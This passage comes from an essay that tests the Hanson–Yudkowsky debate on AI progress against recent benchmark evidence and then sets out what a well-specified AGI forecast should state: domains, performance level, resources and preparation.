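Hanson's reading was better on the evidence available then. The result wasn't evidence about subjects without exact rules and easy practice, and AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. But Yudkowsky was right that the result counted against one part of Hanson's view, because AlphaGo Zero didn't need a store of small insights in a domain where people had spent centuries collecting them.

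### Who has been right since?

The evidence so far supports Yudkowsky on how wide a range of tasks a single system can handle. The same language model can now write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, without its developers having to build a separate product for each. This would have been very surprising if competence had required separate engineering in every domain.

However, unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models became capable by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many of the small insights Hanson had in mind. The models acquired these insights through one training method, but they still needed them. This dependence on human writing is also what Bach dislikes about the models.

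Hanson has been right so far that progress would spread widely. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out, and it also trailed a new model from Meta, as Willison (2026) notes. Even on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI had a large lead in September, Anthropic's next model had the highest score with the standard harness by November. A compact method doesn't give one company a lasting lead if its rivals can learn the method or find it themselves.

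The evidence on speed is less clear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked at the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135. Over a year, the old rate makes the tasks 3.3 times longer and the new rate 6.5 times. Greenblatt had thought progress might be even faster, and he noted that there had been no very large jumps even though developers had greatly increased the amount of training.

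A year later ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 looked like one, but a test can make steady progress look sudden if most of its tasks are about equally hard. If every game in a test needs a skill of between 60 and 65 on some scale, a model that improves steadily from 50 to 70 will go from failing every game to passing them all, and most of its improvement won't show in its scores. Astra's unchanged score on Artificial Analysis's index is another reason not to treat the jump as a sudden rise in ability at everything.

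Overall, progress has been faster than Hanson's account suggests, but much more evenly spread than Yudkowsky's suggests. This doesn't settle what would happen if AI systems took over most of the work of designing their successors. As the table of values for r shows, modest gains from feedback today could be followed by very large ones later.

### What a forecast should specify

A forecast of AGI needs to state at least four things: the domains, the level of performance, the resources and the preparation allowed.

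A forecast can give a fixed list of domains or a rule for choosing them. A fixed list is easier to check, but developers can train for it. Domains drawn at random after training are harder to prepare for. The forecast should also state whether physical tasks count and whether one system has to handle all the domains.

Setting the level of performance required for AGI takes a comparison group, such as the median worker in each job, and a rule for how many tasks the system has to pass. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten tasks, and the results are independent. It has a 93% chance of passing at least eight, as Marcus and Brundage require, but only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The Metaculus questions require every task, so one difficult task can delay the AGI date by years.

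If a definition of AGI doesn't limit resources such as money, time, energy and computing power, a machine could count as AGI while costing far more than the workers it outperforms.

Preparation covers what the system trained on, what tools it has and how much help people give it during the test. The surrounding software can make a large difference to the score even when the model is the same. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one version of that software and 99.9% with another.

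A question that met these conditions might be: "By the end of 2029, will a single AI system do at least 80 of 100 jobs as well as the median worker in each, for no more than that worker's wages, after no more training than a new employee gets?" An independent body would draw the jobs at random from a national list of occupations after the developer had finished training the system.

Small changes to this question would change what it forecasts. If the developer could see the list of jobs in advance, a system with 100 separately trained skills might pass. Without the limit on wages, a system might pass years before any employer wanted to use it. If the list left out manual jobs, the answer could be yes before any machine could replace a plumber.
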